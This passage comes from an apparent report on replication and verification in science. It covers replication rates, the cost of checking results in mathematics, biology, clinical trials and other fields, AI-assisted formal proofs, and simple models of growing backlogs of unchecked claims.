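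Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The published studies had better luck than the replications, whose luck was only average. It affects SCORE because the teams replicated only positive results. Tyner and colleagues counted 3,066 claims in a subsample of 200 papers, and about 90% were significant.

SCORE's replications had far more statistical power than those in the example, but a power of 99.6% falls to about 64% if the true effect is half the size originally reported. This problem was worse in the 2015 psychology project. Holzmeister and colleagues say its replications were too small and that its 36% replication rate may understate the share of genuine effects. They recommend planning for an effect half to two-thirds the original size. When the original result only just reached significance, this requires a sample six to ten times as large as the original.

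The replication rate also depends on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose an original study of 206 people reports a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.15 (the sample sizes are the medians in SCORE). The replication succeeds by the usual test because its result is significant and in the same direction. It fails the strictest test because its 95% confidence interval, about 0.07 to 0.23, excludes the original 0.25. If the replication had found 0.05, it would have failed the usual test too, but passed the most lenient one, which pools the two studies, because the pooled correlation of about 0.11 is significant. The lenient test makes sense only if journals publish results regardless of how they turn out, and they don't. The strictest test counts a real but exaggerated effect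 as a failure. Significance in the same direction is a reasonable compromise, though it doesn't establish whether a finding is true.

Which studies get repeated also depends on feasibility. SCORE drew its papers at random, but teams then chose the ones they had the skills and money to repeat, and psychology's share rose from 25% of eligible papers to 35% of completed ones. The Brazilian project left out any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat once. Nobody knows whether expensive research replicates better or worse than cheap research, so there is no obvious way to correct for this selection.

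Replicators make mistakes too. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their protocols in 95% of replications. After posting their first results, the organisers found errors in their own data handling and revised 26 replications. These problems don't seem to explain much of the low success rate, because the rejected replications succeeded about as often as the accepted ones. Repeats of the same experiment in different laboratories also agreed somewhat better with one another than with the original, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the published results.

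Sometimes it isn't clear what a faithful repeat would be. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used Barack Obama to study political behaviour. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, which is often unknown.

All these problems could make the literature look worse than it is, but others make it look better. A replication that copies a flawed design will usually copy its error, so a finding can replicate and still be wrong. A failed replication can still be strong evidence against a hypothesis, even though it has several possible causes. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate for the 2015 psychology project in which a hypothesis had a median 56% chance of being true before its replication. A success raised this to 98% and a failure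 lowered it to 6%. The 6% may be too low, because they consider those replications quite small. Still, most of the hypotheses that failed were probably false, or true only in a much weaker form.

### The argument over "crisis"

Researchers began to speak of a replication crisis in the early 2010s, but some think "crisis" is the wrong word. Daniele Fanelli, who studies bias and misconduct in research, argued in 2018 that the problems are real but vary greatly between fields, do not distort most of the literature, and show no clear sign of growing. SCORE partly supports the last point, since replication rates did not change significantly between papers from 2009 and papers from 2018. It gives less support to the idea that the problems are confined to a few fields, at least within the social sciences, where all six disciplines had similar rates.

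Another objection is that nobody knows what the replication rate ought to be. Scientists who test unlikely ideas should expect many false leads, and if all their findings replicated, their questions would probably be too safe. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* quotes Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, who regards a failed replication as a mystery that can lead to discoveries. Loewi's summer frogs are an example. But somebody has to attempt the replication and then investigate the failure, which doesn't happen for most findings.

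Clarke and colleagues disagree and consider it premature to declare psychology's crisis over, because replications are still so rare. Tyner and colleagues avoid the word "crisis" in their conclusions and describe the problem as overconfidence, meaning that people treat published claims as more certain than they are. This seems the most useful description, because a 50% success rate does limited harm if readers treat a new finding as roughly an even bet, but much more if a doctor or a government takes it as settled. Calling the situation a crisis also suggests that science used to be more reliable, which none of these projects measured.

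### Whether reforms have helped

Since the early 2010s, many journals have started to require data and code. More researchers also preregister their studies, which means publishing the analysis plan before they collect the data. SCORE's papers are mostly too old to show the full effect of these changes.

The most direct evidence on newer work is encouraging but limited. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* describes a project that replicates randomly chosen recent papers. In 10 of the first 12 reports (83%), all or most of the main findings replicated, while the psychologists the team surveyed had predicted 55%. With only 12 reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%, so the old rate of roughly half is only just outside the range.

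The same project found that replicable papers can have other faults. Eight of the 12 papers contained errors or imprecise descriptions, which were serious in three cases, and seven exaggerated the importance of their results. Seven of the studies were preregistered, but only two of those followed their plan or acknowledged every departure from it.

There is better evidence that scientists share more of their data, which makes errors easier to find if someone looks for them. Miske and colleagues found data more often for recent papers, and Clearer Thinking found that authors in top psychology journals now usually make their data public. But among the papers that Miske's team could test, the newer ones were no more likely to reproduce.

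### Findings that nobody repeated

To measure what share of findings anyone has replicated, rather than what share of papers are replications, researchers take a set of papers and look for later studies that tried to repeat them. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* reports that only 1% of the articles in its sample had been cited by a replication attempt. For biomedicine, *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* reports replication attempts for 8 of 259 articles (3%), and these often repeated only part of the original study.

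The main exception comes from economics. *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics* (Berry, Coffman and colleagues, 2017) found at least a partial replication for 29% of 70 empirical papers that the *American Economic Review* published in 2010. About seven in ten had none, even though the journal is one of the most prestigious in the field and the papers had had several years to attract attention.

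These studies miss replications that came later or that did not cite the original as the work they were repeating. They also count a whole paper as replicated when someone has repeated any part of it. The 200 SCORE papers averaged about 15 claims each, so a paper with one replicated claim may have about 14 others that nobody has retested.

Attempts to collect every known replication lead to much the same conclusion. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) say in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that for more than 95% of psychological research, nobody knows whether it would replicate. A newer database from FORRT, a network that promotes open research, covers many disciplines and lists 4,406 original findings with at least one replication or reproduction (*Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas*). Its coverage is incomplete, but that total is still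 small compared with the more than 10 million studies and other works that scientists publish every year.

Even a famous claim can go decades without being independently replicated. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago, much earlier than any previously known trace of people in the Americas. The New York Times reports that almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026 that team announced that people had lived there at some time between 8,200 and 4,200 years ago. The original archaeologists dispute this.

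Because laboratories replicate so few findings, faster publication hardly changes the proportion that go unrepeated. If laboratories replicate 3% of findings, and output grows by a third while the number of replications stays the same, the unrepeated share rises from 97% to 97.75%. But the number of unrepeated findings rises by more than a third, and so does the number of false ones among them, unless the new findings are more reliable than the old.

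## What a check costs in different fields

The number of unrepeated findings depends on how many appear and what it takes to check each one. A check can take anything from a few hours of computing to decades of following the same people. Cory-Wright points out in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that no single procedure can verify claims in every science.

To repeat an experiment, a laboratory first has to learn exactly what the original team did. Papers leave out much of this, including skills that scientists learn through practice, such as how to keep a difficult line of cells alive. The laboratory also needs the same materials, which may include a strain of mice or a piece of engineered DNA that only the original team has. It needs skilled people and time on instruments, and Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.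 Then it has to wait while cells grow, reactions finish or patients recover.

Some checks would be unethical. Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to smoke, and once doctors know that a drug saves lives, they can't withhold it from half their patients to repeat the trial. Other checks are impossible because the event happened only once, as with a volcanic eruption or an exploding star.

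AI can shorten the reading, planning and analysis. It does much less to shorten the waiting, and it can't repeat a past event.

### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs used to take a lot of work to check. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to repair it before succeeding with Richard Taylor's help.

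A computer can check a proof if someone first rewrites it in a formal language such as Lean, spelling out every definition and step, including those a human reader would find obvious. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Because a proof establishes a theorem for every case it covers, rather than for a sample, checking it requires no new data, and one sound check is enough.

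Rewriting a proof in a form that a computer can check used to take years. China Science Daily's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) reports that 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of Lean.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the platform the AI agents worked on had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. So the team rebuilt the whole proof as one project, set to fail if any gap remained or if the proof used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second checking program, written independently by other developers, also accepted every step. A complete build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, so nearly all the effort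 goes into translating the proof into Lean.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the translation cost $300,000, based on the roughly six billion tokens (small units of text) that the agents produced and the list price of a comparable model. Anthropic's own cost was probably lower, though the estimate leaves out staff. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received £1 million for a five-year project to formalise the same theorem by hand, though the project also had broader aims. Smaller results now cost far less. Three Anthropic researchers used personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

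A second project that autumn dealt with a proof too long for any one person to check. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff formalised it in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. None of the errors they found in the published work overturned the classification, and most were minor, but 34 departures from it were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way. A week later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*,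 a machine-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes, so the claim is true of all of them. If the conditions of a longer statement contradict one another, it can be empty in the same way without anyone noticing.

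The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it takes one line, and a separate tool confirmed that Claude had proved exactly the intended statement. The classification of finite simple groups is harder, because a reader also has to check the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. The Fermat project also includes intermediate theorems named after the mathematicians Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, but proves them only in the special cases it needs. Its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

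The checking software can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that allowed Lean to accept a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including those Anthropic used, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It is no reason to doubt the real proof. Buzzard searched that proof's code for tricks and found only about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, all harmless. But an important proof should go through more than one checking program, as this one did.

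Understanding the proof is the largest remaining task. Buzzard already put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and wrote that the formal version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. Anthropic published the files without comments, and about two in five of their theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word. The files also need upkeep. When Anthropic moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

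Buzzard helps maintain Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. Mathlib has about 3,000 proposed contributions open, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, and does not currently accept reviews by AI. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's AI mathematicians, expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. So mathematics also has a backlog, but it increasingly consists of correct results that few people have read.

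### Computation and re-analysis

Running the same code again on the same data often takes minutes, though it can take as much computing as the original when the work involved training a large AI model or simulating the climate. Getting the data and code usually takes the most effort. SCORE's analysts rarely matched the published numbers exactly when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. In the cancer biology project, Errington and colleagues asked the original scientists for their data and received nothing for 68% of the experiments.

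AI agents should reduce the labour of this kind of check, because they are good at rebuilding an analysis from a written description and translating old code. But they can't recover a dataset that its owner has lost or won't share.

In some computing problems, the check is part of the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for better algorithms by generating many candidates, running each one and keeping those with the highest scores. This works when a program can measure success directly, such as by timing how fast an algorithm sorts a list. If AlphaEvolve searches for a new catalyst, however, it can only score candidates in a simulation, and a chemist still has to make the catalyst and measure what it does.

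### Materials and chemistry

A predicted material needs two checks, because someone has to make it before anyone can measure its properties. A failed synthesis is hard to interpret, because the compound may be unstable or the chemist may have used the wrong temperature.

Laboratories can check a result quickly when the recipe is simple and enough people care about it. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a compound called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. The ingredients were common and the recipe needed little more than a furnace. Within about a month, laboratories in several countries had made the compound and largely settled that it was not a superconductor. An impurity, copper sulphide, explained the sudden drop in resistance that had looked like superconductivity. Much of the work went into making samples pure enough to show this.

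Checking one common compound may take days or weeks, which is fast compared with biology. But GNoME alone gave chemists 381,000 candidates, and hardly any predicted material gets that much time.

### Cells and animals

The cancer biology project gives the fullest account of what it takes to repeat laboratory experiments. Errington and colleagues selected 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. They dropped 83 after corresponding with the original scientists. Plans for 87 of the remaining 110 passed peer review. Laboratories started 76 of those, but 26 never produced a result.

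The first obstacle was that none of the papers gave a complete protocol. Even one of the clearer papers omitted the catalogue numbers of the chemicals and how densely the cells had been growing. The original scientists were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments, but for 32% they did not reply or gave no help.

The team then had to get materials, and for 70% of the experiments it had to ask for something that no supplier or repository offered. In one case, the original laboratory agreed to send a piece of engineered DNA, but more than a year later the two institutions had still not completed the legal agreement to transfer it. The team made its own, at extra cost.

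The experiments then ran into biological problems, and only 25 of the 87 planned went ahead without changes to the protocol. One team wanted to test whether brain tumours grow some of their own blood vessels. Before it could inject tumour cells into mice, it needed at least 80% of them to carry a working copy of an added gene. It obtained new cells and new DNA and followed the original scientists' advice, but never reached 80%, and gave up as the costs rose. The team never tested the original claim, so its attempt provided no evidence for or against it.

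The whole process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years.

| Stage | Average length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Laboratory work | 90 |
| Analysis and writing | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

Laboratory work took up less than half of this. If AI eliminated the time spent on design, analysis and writing, a replication would still take 143 weeks, or almost three years. Better records in the original papers might save more time, because they would also prevent some false starts in the laboratory.

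The project budgeted $25,000 per paper but spent an average of $52,574 on each of the 29 papers for which laboratory work began. Errington and colleagues describe this as about $53,000 per experiment, but their accounts show that it is a per-paper average, and most of these papers involved several experiments. The total was about $1.52 million, or roughly $30,500 for each of the 50 completed experiments. The real cost was higher, because these sums exclude the project's own staff and the materials that suppliers donated.

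The Brazilian project shows how cheap a replication in biology can be if the organisers choose inexpensive experiments. They capped the cost at about $1,300 per replication and allowed only materials that anyone could buy. Laboratories completed about 80% of the planned replications, compared with about a quarter of the planned experiments in the cancer project.

Only 90 of the 143 completed replications were valid. Even if every attempt had cost the full $1,300, each valid one would have cost about $2,100, a small fraction of the cancer project's figure. The work was inexpensive but unreliable, and only nine of the 60 experiments got the three valid replications the organisers had wanted.

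Many of the invalid attempts resulted from a misunderstanding about what counts as a separate measurement. In *Brazilian Scientists Evaluate Reproducibility in Biomedical Research* (Bradford), Olavo Amaral, who started the project, gives the example of a method that calls for "an n of three". This could mean three independent experiments on different days or three small samples from a single dish of cells. Three samples from one dish share whatever was odd about that dish, so they provide little evidence of whether the result would recur. Experienced scientists read the same instruction differently, and better equipment would not have solved that.

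### Clinical trials

A trial of a new drug is much slower and more expensive than any experiment in a dish. Late-stage trials typically involve 300 to 3,000 volunteers and last one to four years, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimated the cost of 138 trials behind drugs the agency approved in 2015 and 2016. The median was $19 million, and half of the trials cost between about $12 million and $33 million. Those trials are more than a decade old, so a similar one today probably costs more. Even the old median would cover about 360 of the cancer project's replication studies.

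The cost of a check depends heavily on the size of the effect. In the invented trial of a blood-pressure drug, scarring improved in 24% of patients on the drug and 12% of those on placebo. A second team that wants an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large, at the usual 5% threshold, needs about 320 patients. If chance inflated the first result and scarring really improves in only 18% of patients on the drug, the team needs about 1,100. Smaller and more doubtful benefits are therefore more expensive to check, even though they are the claims that most need checking.

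AI has made it very easy to generate ideas for such trials. Co-Scientist's search across 2,300 drugs and 34 cancers covered 78,200 possible pairings, and a $19 million trial for each would cost about $1.5 trillion. Nobody would run them all, since far cheaper cell and animal experiments eliminate most candidates first. But a candidate that passes those experiments must still be tested in patients, and there may be few with the right disease who are willing to join.

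### Long studies and single events

Some questions about health take decades to answer. The Framingham Heart Study began enrolling 5,209 residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948, and researchers still follow their descendants. A team repeating one of its long-term findings from scratch might not live to see the result.

Usually, a team can test the finding in weeks, as some of SCORE's teams did, by using data from another study that recorded the same habits and illnesses in different people. This isn't possible when no other study measured the same thing in the same way. The test is also less independent than it looks if a hidden cause, such as income, distorts both studies.

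Physics and astronomy often depend on one very expensive instrument. In 2011 physicists working on an experiment called OPERA reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. Repeating the measurement elsewhere would have required another particle beam hundreds of kilometres long. Checking the result was affordable only because a second detector already stood in the same underground laboratory. It found that neutrinos from the same beam did not travel faster than light, and the OPERA team traced its own result to a badly connected cable.

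A one-time event can be measured independently only if more than one instrument is running when it happens. Three detectors recorded neutrinos from a nearby supernova in 1987, so astronomers could compare independent records of it. If only one had been running, they could have re-examined its data, but a new measurement would have had to wait for another nearby supernova. Archaeologists have a similar problem, because excavation destroys part of what they study.

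### Where unchecked results should gather

The figures below are rough and not strictly comparable. The middle columns show how fast AI systems have produced claims and what it takes to check one.

| Field | Output of claims | Cost and time of one check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | ten open problems solved by one OpenAI model, announced in August 2026 | about $300,000 and 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem; three days on personal subscriptions for a smaller theorem | people's time to read and understand |
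| Computation and re-analysis | machine-written papers for under $15 each | often minutes to days, if data and code exist | missing data and code |
| Materials and chemistry | 2.2 million predicted structures from one project | days to weeks for a simple compound | making a pure sample |
| Cells and animals | five ranked explanations in two days | up to $1,300 for a simple experiment; about $53,000 and nearly four years for a cancer paper | missing methods, materials, growth |
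| Clinical trials | 78,200 drug and cancer pairings in one search | about $19 million and one to four years | patients, time, ethics |
| Long-term health studies | 190 formulaic papers from one dataset in nine months, AI's share unknown | weeks with a second dataset; otherwise years or decades | time |
| Single instruments and events | no good count | months with a second record; otherwise often impossible | uniqueness |

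If scientists chose what to check based on cost, unchecked claims would accumulate in fields where claims are cheap to produce and expensive to test. Few direct counts by field exist, so this is an inference from costs, and it leads to different conclusions for hypotheses and findings.

Untested hypotheses will probably accumulate in drug discovery, biology and materials science, where a computer can propose them but only a laboratory or a hospital can test them. Unrepeated trial findings probably won't accumulate as quickly, because a new trial costs about as much as repeating an old one, so AI can't suddenly multiply the number of completed trials. The backlog of unrepeated findings will probably be worst in research on existing health data, where an AI system can produce a publishable association in an afternoon but an independent check may need thousands of new people.

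The evidence only partly fits this. Psychology made up a larger share of the papers that SCORE's teams repeated than of those they could have chosen, as one would expect if they favoured studies that were easier to run. The Brazilian project, whose organisers deliberately chose simple experiments, finished far more of its planned work than the cancer project did.

The link between cost and replication is less clear when comparing whole fields. In counts of papers that anyone had tried to replicate, a leading economics journal came out far ahead of biomedicine, and psychology came last. Many psychology experiments need little more than a questionnaire and some volunteers, so on cost alone psychology should do better than biomedicine. The samples differ in age and prestige, which could account for some of the gap. Still, scientists leave many cheap checks undone, probably because they gain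 so little from doing them. Lower costs would let a field afford more replications but wouldn't give scientists a reason to do them.

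## How a backlog grows, and when it does harm

The size of a backlog depends on how fast claims arrive and how fast laboratories test them. Suppose *a* claims arrive each year and laboratories can test *c*. If *a* is larger, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* each year, and the share of claims tested approaches *c*/*a*. If *c* is larger, laboratories clear the backlog and have spare capacity.

In a field where scientists propose 120 hypotheses a year and can test 100, 83% of hypotheses get a test and the backlog grows by 20 a year. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 240 a year, the share tested halves to 42%, but the backlog grows seven times as fast, by 140 a year. After ten years, 1,400 hypotheses are waiting, and laboratories testing them in order would need 14 years to reach the newest. For published findings, doubling the output only about doubles the backlog's yearly growth, because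 laboratories already leave nearly all findings unreplicated.

Lists of hypotheses don't grow forever, because scientists lose interest in old ideas or find that newer work has made them pointless. If a fifth of the waiting hypotheses drop out each year, the backlog in the example levels off at 700, where the 140 that drop out each year equal the yearly surplus. In general, it settles at (*a* − *c*)/*d*, where *d* is the share that drops out each year. So a backlog can stop growing even when testing hasn't caught up. The scientists who reported in Google's survey that their backlog had shrunk may have tested their old ideas or given up on them.

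Published findings drop out of the backlog much more slowly, because a paper stays in the literature after its author has moved on, and other people can still use it.

### Testing capacity can change too

The simple model treats all tests as equally informative. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) allows for differences by defining verification pressure as the number of claims, multiplied by the resources needed to get decisive evidence about one claim, divided by the capacity for checking. A field can check every claim when the pressure is 1 or less. Above 1, the share it can check is 1 divided by the pressure.

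Suppose a field has $10 million a year for checking 1,000 claims, and each check costs $50,000. Checking every claim would cost five times the budget, so the pressure is 5 and laboratories can check 20% of the claims. You et al. also divide the cost of a check by its decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the checks in this field score 0.5, the effective cost doubles and the share falls to 10%. A simulation that is cheap to run can therefore have a high effective cost if it captures little of the real process.

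Capacity might even fall because output is rising. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review, where reviewers volunteer their time and offer more when they expect to read valuable work. Ambitious papers used to take much effort, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. As AI reduces that effort, editors find it harder to tell the two groups apart, and more of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers. Reviewers respond by offering less time. Beyond a certain point in the model, making papers easier to produce stops increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if editors make the best possible decisions. This wouldn't happen if editors could observe quality directly.

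The evidence Achim cites supports rising pressure better than falling capacity. Submissions to Elsevier's journals rose about 20% in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature's rose more than 30%. On one large submission system, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers accepted at least as many in total as before. Much of the fall in that share also came before AI writing tools were common.

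### The slowest stage

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup of a project when only part of it becomes faster. If a stage takes a share *p* of the project's time and a tool makes that stage *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies this to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes to work such as breeding mice, recruiting patients, getting ethics approval and winning a grant, which takes 12 to 18 months.

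| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Whole project if AI is 10 times faster | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times faster | 1.05 times faster |
| 27% | 1.3 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |

The second row is roughly the share that design, analysis and writing took in the cancer biology replications. The last row matches a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law allows a tenfold gain if 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part almost instantaneous. However, the 90% is an assumption. If the true figure were 50%, a century of progress would take 50 years.

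Amdahl's law describes one project from start to finish. In a whole field, many projects run at once, and the stage with the least capacity limits the total. If scientists propose 60 hypotheses a year and laboratories can test 100, the laboratories are partly idle. If an AI system raises proposals to 600 a year, completed tests rise from 60 to 100, a gain of two-thirds. The other 500 proposals join the backlog each year, and proposing even more would not increase the number of tests.

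When laboratories can't test more hypotheses, AI can still help by improving the ones they test. If those 100 tests used to produce 10 successes and AI raises the success rate to 30%, the same laboratories get 30. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four quantities: productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Doubling any of the four doubles the result. This can fit with a bottleneck because they measure design productivity as the chance that a test succeeds, which reflects the quality of the candidates rather than their number.

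### What happened in software

The most detailed measurements of such a bottleneck come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The figures below combine the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

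| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and this human work, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that extra code adds little unless people also do more of this work.

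Even the extra releases may not have been worth much to users. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have had time to find them.

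Programmers may adopt AI just as they are getting busier, which would inflate the estimates. To test for this, the researchers looked at programmers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting increase in commits. Each release may also contain more new features than it used to, which a count of releases would not show. The gap could narrow because newer tools also take over some of the later stages.

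Laboratory science could lose more of the gain between stages than software does, because a programmer can run a test in seconds while a biologist may wait months. But the comparison works better for hypotheses than for findings. Few people depend on an untested hypothesis or on unreleased code. A scientist can publish a finding that nobody else has repeated, so a lack of replications doesn't hold back publication the way a lack of reviewers holds back a software release.

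### Could the gap widen 30,000-fold?

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo gives by far the largest estimate of how quickly verification could fall behind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Mo extends both rates over five years, which allows eight full doublings at the slower rate (2⁸ = 256) and 15 at the faster one (2¹⁵ = 32,768). Mo concludes that the verification gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in that time if people's capacity to check stays constant.

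The arithmetic is right, but its conclusion holds only if the number of claims grows as fast as the length of the tasks agents can handle. An agent that can handle a 40-hour task rather than a one-hour task may produce one large analysis instead of 40 small ones. The number of claims also depends on how many agents people run, what they pay for and how much of the output they publish. In software, 17 times as much code led to only 1.3 times as many releases.

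The number of claims would have to triple every year to grow 250-fold in five years, and grow nearly eightfold every year to grow 30,000-fold. If journal submissions kept growing by 20% to 30% a year, they would reach about 2.5 to 3.7 times their starting level in that time. Growth could speed up, but it would have to speed up enormously to reach even the bottom of Mo's range.

Checking won't stay constant either. Computers can now check long mathematical proofs, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects fields to speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove their validation bottlenecks. Mo is probably right that the gap will widen in many fields, but the extrapolation doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much.

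Counting only hypotheses, it is easy to imagine growth of several hundredfold, because a single project has already proposed 381,000 stable materials. Whether that growth would matter depends on how many of the hypotheses are worth testing.

### When a long list is harmless

Nobody loses much if the hypotheses at the bottom of a list are never tested, provided the best ones are at the top. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) analyse this situation mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. A scientist is looking for something that works, such as a molecule that attaches to a protein. A predictive model ranks the candidates by their probability of success. The scientist tests them from the top down, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of testing it.

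Suppose a scientist has 100 candidates, about five of which would work, and a test costs 2% of what a success is worth. A candidate is then worth testing only if it has at least a 2% chance of working. Without a useful ranking, each candidate has a 5% chance, and the scientist needs about 20 tests on average to find one that works. If an AI system identifies ten candidates with a 35% chance each, leaving the other 90 with less than 2% each, the search takes about three tests on average, never more than ten, and succeeds almost 99% of the time. The other 90 can stay untested indefinitely. One or two of them would probably work, but finding them would cost more than it was worth.

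Better prediction can also increase the demand for tests. If 100 candidates each had a 1% chance of success, that might be too low to justify testing any of them. If an AI system then picked out ten with an 8% chance, those ten would be worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues regard AI and testing capacity as complements because better hypotheses make each test more valuable. A growing backlog can be a sign that AI has made more projects worth pursuing.

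Slow tests reduce the benefit of a good ranking. When a test takes years, the scientist may not be able to wait for one result before starting the next test. With ten candidates, each with a 35% chance of success, and the same costs, the best plan is to start seven tests at once. Testing one at a time would use an average of three, so slow testing takes up more capacity as well as more time.

The main weakness of the argument is that it depends on the ranking being accurate. If the predicted probabilities are wrong, good ideas can wait indefinitely behind bad ones. In the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, experts' early ratings of AI ideas held up poorly, which suggests that this is a real risk. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay suggests a simple check. Whenever a laboratory tests the top candidates, it could also test two or three from lower down and compare the success rates over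 many rounds. These extra tests could reveal errors in the model that testing only the favourites might never expose, and could provide data where the model has little.

The argument also depends on one success being enough. That is reasonable for a team that needs one molecule, but a regulator who wants to know which of 100 chemicals cause cancer needs an answer for each one. Every untested chemical leaves a gap in what the regulator knows, even if the list is well ranked.

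Ranking takes effort too. At ten minutes each, 100,000 proposals would take one person about eight years of full-time work. AI can do the ranking, but *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that at some point an experiment may be worth more than another round of refining ideas.

### More findings, and more false ones

Agrawal and colleagues assume for simplicity that a test never gives a false positive. Real tests do, so running more first tests also produces more false findings. The calculation for 1,000 candidate drugs at the start of this report can be written as a general formula.

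Of *N* hypotheses, *N* × prior are true, and a study detects each of these with a probability equal to its power. That gives *N* × prior × power true positives. The remaining *N* × (1 − prior) are false, and a share equal to the significance threshold passes by chance. The positive predictive value, or the share of positive findings that are true, is therefore:

prior × power / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

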